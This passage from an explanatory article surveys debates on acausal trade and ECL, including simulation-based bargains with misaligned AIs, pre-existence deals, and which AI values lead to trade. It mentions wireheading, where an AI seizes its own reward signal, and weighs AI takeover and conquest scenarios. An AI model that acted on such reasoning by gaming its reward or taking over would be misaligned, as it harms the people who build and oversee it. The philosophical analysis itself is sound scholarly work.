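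Critics also doubt that an AI should expect such offers. Nate Soares sees no particular reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replies that a successful humanity would have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this period. Soares also suspects that humanity's success or failure is already largely settled. If success depended on 75 more coin flips all landing the right way, there would be about 4 × 10²² failed branches of history for every successful one, and the survivors could hardly buy the losers a single star, even with everything they owned. Matolcsi thinks the relevant chance is that any civilization roughly like ours succeeds, which could be much higher.

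In the comments on the post, Lucius Bushnaq objects that an AI that wins can run simulations too. Suppose humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it did. Weighted by probability, that is 1,000 simulations. An AI that almost always wins needs to run only about 100,000 of its own to make a young AI 99 percent confident that it is not in one of humanity's. Matolcsi answers that most of the resources go to the payments, not the simulations. Some humans would give many planets to save Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally would not outbid them. This answer is less convincing for an AI that wants only to survive, because a victorious AI could promise survival to all its simulated copies. Matolcsi admits not knowing how to reason about that strategy.

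The promise may not be credible. Wei Dai points out in the same discussion that nothing people do today would bind their distant successors, who may see no reason to spend planets on keeping it. Another commenter, replying to Davidson, worries about free-riding. There are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all, so each can hope that others will reward it without rewarding anyone itself. Davidson suggests that simulators could reward only those who reward others, but isn't sure civilizations would arrive at this arrangement. These doubts lower the probability of a reward. In the example of 200 units for 1, the agent should refuse if that probability is below 0.5 percent.

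### Deals made before anyone exists

A coin toss will decide whether a paperclip-maker or a staple-maker comes to exist and control a world's 100 units of material. Each agent's utility would be the square root of the number of units made into its own product. If the winner uses all the material for its own product, each possible agent has an even chance of √100 = 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5. If the winner always makes 50 units of each product, each gets √50, or about 7.07, whichever way the coin lands, so before the toss both would prefer the equal split.

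The gain comes from diminishing returns. If utility were proportional to the amount, 50 units for certain would be worth no more than an even chance of 100 or nothing. One reader of Alexander's story similarly argues that its AIs would have much less reason to compromise if their utility were linear.

Once the coin has landed and the paperclip-maker exists, splitting lowers its utility from 10 to 7.07. Armstrong argues in *Acausal trade* that the paperclip-maker therefore has no reason to split. He compares its position with the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega gives a large sum to anyone it predicts would pay $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

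An agent that considered the problem in advance would make itself the kind of agent that pays. But if it first hears of the problem when Omega announces tails, it has nothing to gain by paying. Armstrong makes this clearer by replacing the coin with arithmetic. If Omega's demand depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323, an agent that is briefly unsure should work out the answer rather than rush to commit to paying.

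An agent can prepare for many such problems, but not before it exists. By the time the paperclip-maker can agree to the split, it has already won, so "never-existence insurance always arrives too late". Armstrong distinguishes this from the usual argument against causal decision theory, that agents using it would profit by switching to another theory. An agent that refuses a pre-existence deal would never profit by changing its mind.

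He allows three exceptions. First, someone might simulate both possible agents beforehand and let them negotiate. Agreeing would benefit the simulated agents but not the agent that later exists, unless that agent can't tell whether it is one of the simulations. Second, a large network of agents might enforce the deal, so that complying would benefit the agent in the usual way. Third, the worlds in which the agent never existed might be real, and the agent might care about them, in which case the deal is ordinary acausal trade. An agent with purely local values doesn't care about those other worlds, so the third exception doesn't apply to it. The first two still could, but the first requires the agent to be unsure where it is, and the second requires others to be able to reach it.

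The AIs in Alexander's story rely on enforcement. The elder demands that 9-tsiak spare any civilization that might one day build a superintelligence, and vows to destroy AIs that haven't made the same promise. A reader called Loquat objects that any AI considering this demand already exists, and that an AI whose creators died before building it can't punish anyone. On this view, an AI should make peace with the rivals it meets and conquer younger civilizations before they build more rivals. This would make sense unless enough existing AIs punish such conquests, and punishing them could be dangerous and use a lot of resources.

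Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, an agent should follow the policy that looked best given its prior beliefs, before any observations, including the observation that it exists. By that standard, splitting was worth 7.07 and keeping everything was worth 5, so the paperclip-maker should split. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse Omega when the time comes, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Defenders of the updateless view take this inconsistency as evidence of a flaw in those theories.

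Critics can reply that an agent that now knows more has no reason to follow its earlier judgment. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Anthony DiGiovanni says he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to stay consistent with choices he would have made before learning which world that was. Dai finds it puzzling that someone with such values would ever want to bind a better-informed later self. DiGiovanni answers that the later self has different incentives. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, but still prefers it to any other specific theory.

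Even if the updateless view is right, it gives only some agents with local values a reason to deal. The deal over the 100 units works because the paperclip-maker wants paperclips in whichever world turns out to be actual, and the staple-maker could have made some there if the paperclip-maker had lost the toss. The deal fails if each possible agent has its own sealed room with 100 units and values only what happens in that room, because the staple-maker, if it exists instead, can't put any paperclips in the paperclip-maker's room. Under an equal split, the paperclip-maker would get 7.07 if it existed and 0 if it didn't, so its expected utility before the toss would be 3.54, compared with 5 if it kept everything. The staple-maker would be worse off by the same amount.

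Similar limits apply to agents that don't yet know which copy they are. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, observes that identical programs can pursue different goals, for example because each refers to itself as "me". A reader replied that a very smart agent would avoid this conflict by changing its goal as soon as it started up. Its new goal would be a weighted sum of its copies' selfish utilities, with each weight equal to the agent's prior probability of being that copy. Others objected that an agent might not know that it has copies, or might have to observe something before it could change its own code.

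An example from the comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* shows what the copies could gain. Someone is about to copy an egoist and then let one of the copies choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, the selfish choice is worth 0.5 to it in advance and the generous choice is worth 1. After the copying, the copy with the choice would take the 1 unit, so the egoist has a reason to change its values first. But this works only because one copy can deliver pleasure to the other. If each copy is in a sealed room and values only what happens there, their weighted sum is

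½u₁(a₁) + ½u₂(a₂).

Each copy controls only the term for its own room, so it maximizes the sum by doing what it would have done anyway.

Dai also considers agents that become selfish by learning. Such an agent begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. If it then examines its values, it will want to keep them as they are. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and return to their earlier values. If they returned to the values they had before the first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all.

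## Which AI systems would have values that lead them to trade

An AI gets its values from the way people build and train it, and those people usually won't be thinking about acausal trade. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects an AI's values to depend on what its makers want and what they can technically build. Evolved beings create the first superintelligent AIs in any civilization, so the values of these AIs should partly reflect those of evolved beings. But it is hard to make an AI do what its makers really want, and Oesterheld expects some civilizations to fail at this or settle for an inferior solution. Because evolved values are complicated, most AIs may instead get a simple approximation of them or a procedure for learning them.

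### How an AI could end up with local values

When training gives an AI only an approximation of the intended goal, that approximation can be local or universe-wide. Suppose the managers of a paperclip factory want an AI that raises output. If the AI learns to want as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, a distant partner can make some for it, but no distant partner can help if it learns to want a high reading on the factory's own production meter. The two AIs could behave identically in the factory for years, as long as the meter was accurate and neither AI had thought about other universes.

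Oesterheld mentions one failure that would make an AI care little about the rest of the multiverse. In wireheading, an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work its makers meant to reward. It then wants a certain state of its own hardware, which a partner in another universe could not offer it, though someone who might be simulating it could. Other failures leave universe-wide values intact, so an AI with a badly mistaken idea of human welfare may still try to promote that idea everywhere. An AI that does exactly what its makers want, by contrast, may care only about one company's accounts.

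Training an AI to follow rules could also give it local values. The case for ECL appeals to concern about outcomes, but Oesterheld points out that many ethical duties concern an agent's own conduct. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, 23.6 percent called their values consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their outcomes, while 44.1 percent identified as deontologists or virtue ethicists, who give more weight to duties or character. An AI whose only concern about lying is that it must not lie itself gains nothing when a distant agent tells the truth. But many people who avoid lying also dislike it when others lie, and Oesterheld counts this as a concern that distant cooperators can address. Training an AI never to lie might produce either attitude.

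Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects that many misaligned AIs, whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended, would have "clearly self-regarding preferences" or be very unsure what they would value on reflection. Whether self-regarding preferences are purely local depends on what the AI regards as itself. If an AI regards every system that runs the same program as itself, a distant partner can help by running another copy and treating it well, but nobody elsewhere can help an AI that regards only the copy in one data center as itself.

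An AI's makers might also deliberately design it not to trade acausally, in which case its refusal would reveal little about what it values.

### A test for universe-wide values

Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* addresses people with "universe-wide values". Suppose an agent accepts that its choices have acausal effects on an enormous number of distant worlds quite different from its own. Its values are universe-wide if it would then say that most of the impact it cares about is in those worlds.

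An agent can pass this test while caring very little about any one distant world. Suppose it gives its own world a weight of 1 and each distant world a weight of 0.001, and its choice has the same effect in its own world and in each of a million others. The distant effects have a total weight of 1,000, so they far outweigh the local one. But an agent that reserves at most a tenth of its concern for everything beyond its own world fails the test, however many worlds it affects. It could still gain something from trade, because its values aren't purely local.

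Finnveden thinks a mixture of this kind probably describes most people's values more realistically. He advises such people on what to advocate and bargain for on behalf of the universe-wide part of their values. An AI might, for example, devote 80 percent of its resources to its owner's business and 20 percent to reducing suffering anywhere. ECL might change how the AI spends the 20 percent, for instance by leading it to support distant agents' goals. But ECL gives it no reason to spend the other 80 percent differently, because no distant agent can improve the owner's business.

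One could argue that the universe-wide part of Finnveden's values should get a larger share because ECL lets it achieve more. He doubts that this argument would move him much, because he feels that learning how large the future could be has already made him about as altruistic as abstract arguments about high stakes can. He also hasn't worked out whether having only partly universe-wide values causes extra trouble for someone hoping to influence agents whose values are fully universe-wide.

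The same advice could apply to an AI that is unsure of its own values, since Finnveden also addresses morally uncertain people. If such an AI thought its values might turn out to be universe-wide, it could let that possibility influence some of its choices. Finnveden says only that AIs in general "might not have universe-wide values" by default. Both this remark and Redwood's expectation are judgments about future AIs, not measurements of existing ones. Ordinary behavior would be weak evidence either way, as the example of the two factory AIs shows. A choice where the AI had to give up something nearby for a benefit it could never observe would be stronger evidence.

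### How local civilizations drop out of the calculation

One way to help distant civilizations is to make any misaligned AI that humanity builds more likely to treat them well, for example by keeping it from becoming spiteful. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much ECL adds to the importance of such work. His model has N distant civilizations, and v(i) is the overlap between our values and those of civilization i. The overlap is 1 if we care as much about benefits to that civilization's values as about benefits to our own, and 0 if we don't care about them at all. The average overlap is f.

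We can benefit our own values by x units or a random civilization's values by 1 unit. Ignoring ECL, the first option is worth x to us and the second is worth f, so we should help the random civilization if f is greater than x.

ECL adds the choices of others. Let c(i) be our acausal influence on civilization i, the probability that our choice brings a matching choice there with it. If we benefit our own values, each civilization is more likely to benefit its own, which is worth x·v(i) to us. If we help a random civilization, each is more likely to do likewise, which is worth f to us. Adding these up over all civilizations gives

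value of benefiting our own values = x · Σ c(i)v(i)

value of helping a random civilization = f · Σ c(i).

Helping is therefore better when f · Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i) is greater than x. ECL has multiplied the worth of helping by Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i), which is the same as

1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (b/a).

Here a is our average influence on civilizations, weighted by how far their values overlap with ours, and b is the same average weighted by how far they don't overlap. If every civilization shares either all of our values or none, a is our average influence on those that share them and b is our average influence on the rest.

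For example, suppose two of ten civilizations share our values completely and the other eight not at all, so f is 0.2. Our influence is 0.3 on each of the two and 0.1 on each of the eight. The sum of c(i) is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the sum of c(i)v(i) is 0.6, so the multiplier is about 2.3. ECL therefore raises the value of a unit for a random civilization from 0.2 units for ourselves to about 0.47.

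Finnveden sets c(i) to 0 for civilizations with purely local values. The argument for ECL gives us a reason to help others because we have universe-wide values, and these civilizations have no such reason. Adding ten of them to the example changes neither sum, so the multiplier is still 2.3. We can therefore ignore agents with purely local values when deciding how much ECL should change our choices, in addition to the earlier result that such agents can ignore everyone else's choices.

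But local civilizations can still affect how much good the help does. If a random recipient has a 50% chance of being one of the ten newcomers, and we place no value on what the newcomers want, then f falls to 0.1 and a unit of help to a random civilization is worth half as much as before, whether or not we accept ECL.

To estimate the formula's inputs, Finnveden leaves out local civilizations and those that misaligned AIs control. He gives a one-third chance that on reflection he would hold fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible. In that case, he expects a third of the remaining civilizations to share them. Otherwise he expects to hold complex human values and to care about benefits to other civilizations a tenth as much as about benefits to his own. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives f = 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10, or about 18 percent. He feels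 "pretty clueless" about b/a and guesses one third, which makes the multiplier about 2.5.

| b/a | Multiplier when f is 18 percent | Worth of 1 unit for a random civilization, in units for ourselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | about 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 1/3 | about 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | about 5.6 | 1 |

Finnveden calls his inputs "pretty wild guesses" and suspects that more thought would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. He also finds it a bit shaky to assume that other civilizations face options similar to ours. The formula still shows what the answer depends on. ECL would add little to the concern of people who already care a good deal about alien values, because (1 − f)/f is small for them, but it could make people who care very little care many times more. If our choices are linked only to those of civilizations that share our values, b is 0 and ECL changes nothing.

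### Correlation between humans and AIs

Even an AI with universe-wide values may have no reason to help us, nor we to help it, if our decisions are not linked. In the two-room example, giving was better only if it raised the probability that the other agent gives by more than one third. Oesterheld's general condition is that the gift's value, multiplied by the increase in probability, must exceed the value of what the giver could have kept. If each agent has an 80 percent chance of matching the other's choice, the increase is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the gift must be worth more than 5/3 of what the giver could have kept. If the chance is only 55 percent, the increase is 0.1, and the gift must be worth more than ten times what the giver could have kept.

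Finnveden is unsure whether humans have any such link with distant misaligned AIs. These AIs' minds probably differ from ours more than evolved aliens' minds do, and they are likely to face different decisions, so the case for cooperating with them is weaker. He also doesn't think they control many more civilizations than beings with evolved values do. He therefore expects that including them in his model would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations.

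In his notes on AI values, Oesterheld also worries that a superintelligent AI may know human behavior in such detail that it has no need to cooperate to make our cooperation more likely. He answers that an AI will probably think about this kind of cooperation before it can use its knowledge to work out how many humans cooperate. While it is still ignorant, it should commit to cooperating, because its commitment is evidence that others make similar ones. This answer depends on the order in which an AI learns things. A language model absorbs much human writing early in its training, so it may know a lot about people before it can commit to anything. Oesterheld still concludes that we should try to cooperate with AIs, and notes that acausal reasoning may matter more for them than for other agents because others can read and copy their source code.

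These doubts affect how bad it would be for a misaligned AI to take over. If many distant AIs endorsed its values and were sympathetic to ECL, letting it pursue those values might be evidence that such AIs help us elsewhere. Finnveden thinks this is unlikely to reduce the value of preventing misalignment by more than half. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own, and the argument covers only AIs that have universe-wide values and accept ECL.

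### Agents that correlate mainly with their own kind

Trade requires a link between agents who want different things, since agents with the same goals would mostly help each other anyway. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni doubts that such links are strong enough for ECL to guide the choices of humans and early AIs, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He later wrote that the argument "basically holds up", though he considers other topics more important.

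Jim Buhler made a similar argument in 2023 in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, and considers his version superseded by DiGiovanni's. He argues that two agents' choices are linked only if the agents accept the same decision theory, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Agents who meet all these conditions most likely have a shared origin, such as the same genes or experiences, which also shapes their values. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. A woman's decisions just after lunch are more likely to match those she would have made before lunch than those of a random stranger elsewhere in the multiverse, even if the stranger accepts ECL.

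In Finnveden's formula, this argument makes b/a small, so ECL has little or no effect. Finnveden is less pessimistic, at least about people. The argument for ECL looks much the same whatever one values, which suggests that people with different values respond to it in similar ways. But a person's decision may mostly be evidence about others who closely resemble them, and that resemblance may include shared values. Weighing both points, he treats his decisions as giving at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

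A large number of agents can also make up for weak links between their choices. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share a person's view of suffering as share that person's vision of a good future, but the first group's choices are on average only half as strongly linked to the person's own. The first group still has five times as much total weight. Buhler's argument defeats this reply only if links between agents with different values are so rare or so unpredictable that even a vast number of agents wouldn't help.

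Part of Buhler's case is that people may react differently to the same argument depending on their mood or on who presents it, so even two slightly different versions of one person may not decide alike. An AI that applied a fixed decision procedure might be more consistent, and Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs with the same built-in decision theory could correlate more strongly than those of two humans. Copies of one AI would correlate most strongly, but they would usually share the same goals, except for goals about "me". The most promising trading partners would be AIs that reason alike but have different universe-wide goals, perhaps because different makers gave the same decision theory to systems with different purposes.

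Such partners would also have to work out what the others want. Redwood Research suggests that if training picks an AI's goals more or less at random from the many that would produce good performance, two misaligned AIs are unlikely to share goals. Each goal might then be too rare for a distant agent to guess. Buhler thinks that discovering what one's linked partners value would take impossibly accurate simulations, and that acting on poor guesses would mostly waste resources.

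Oesterheld is more hopeful because a cooperator doesn't need to know which agents it is helping. If the values of distant agents fill a continuous region, a slightly wrong guess benefits somewhat different agents than intended, but if they form small clusters separated by empty space, the same error may benefit no one. He develops this picture for evolved beings, whose values evolution and culture have shaped in ways that others can study. The goals of misaligned AIs may be much more scattered, and Finnveden finds it very difficult to say which changes to a misaligned AI's values would make things better or worse for distant AIs.
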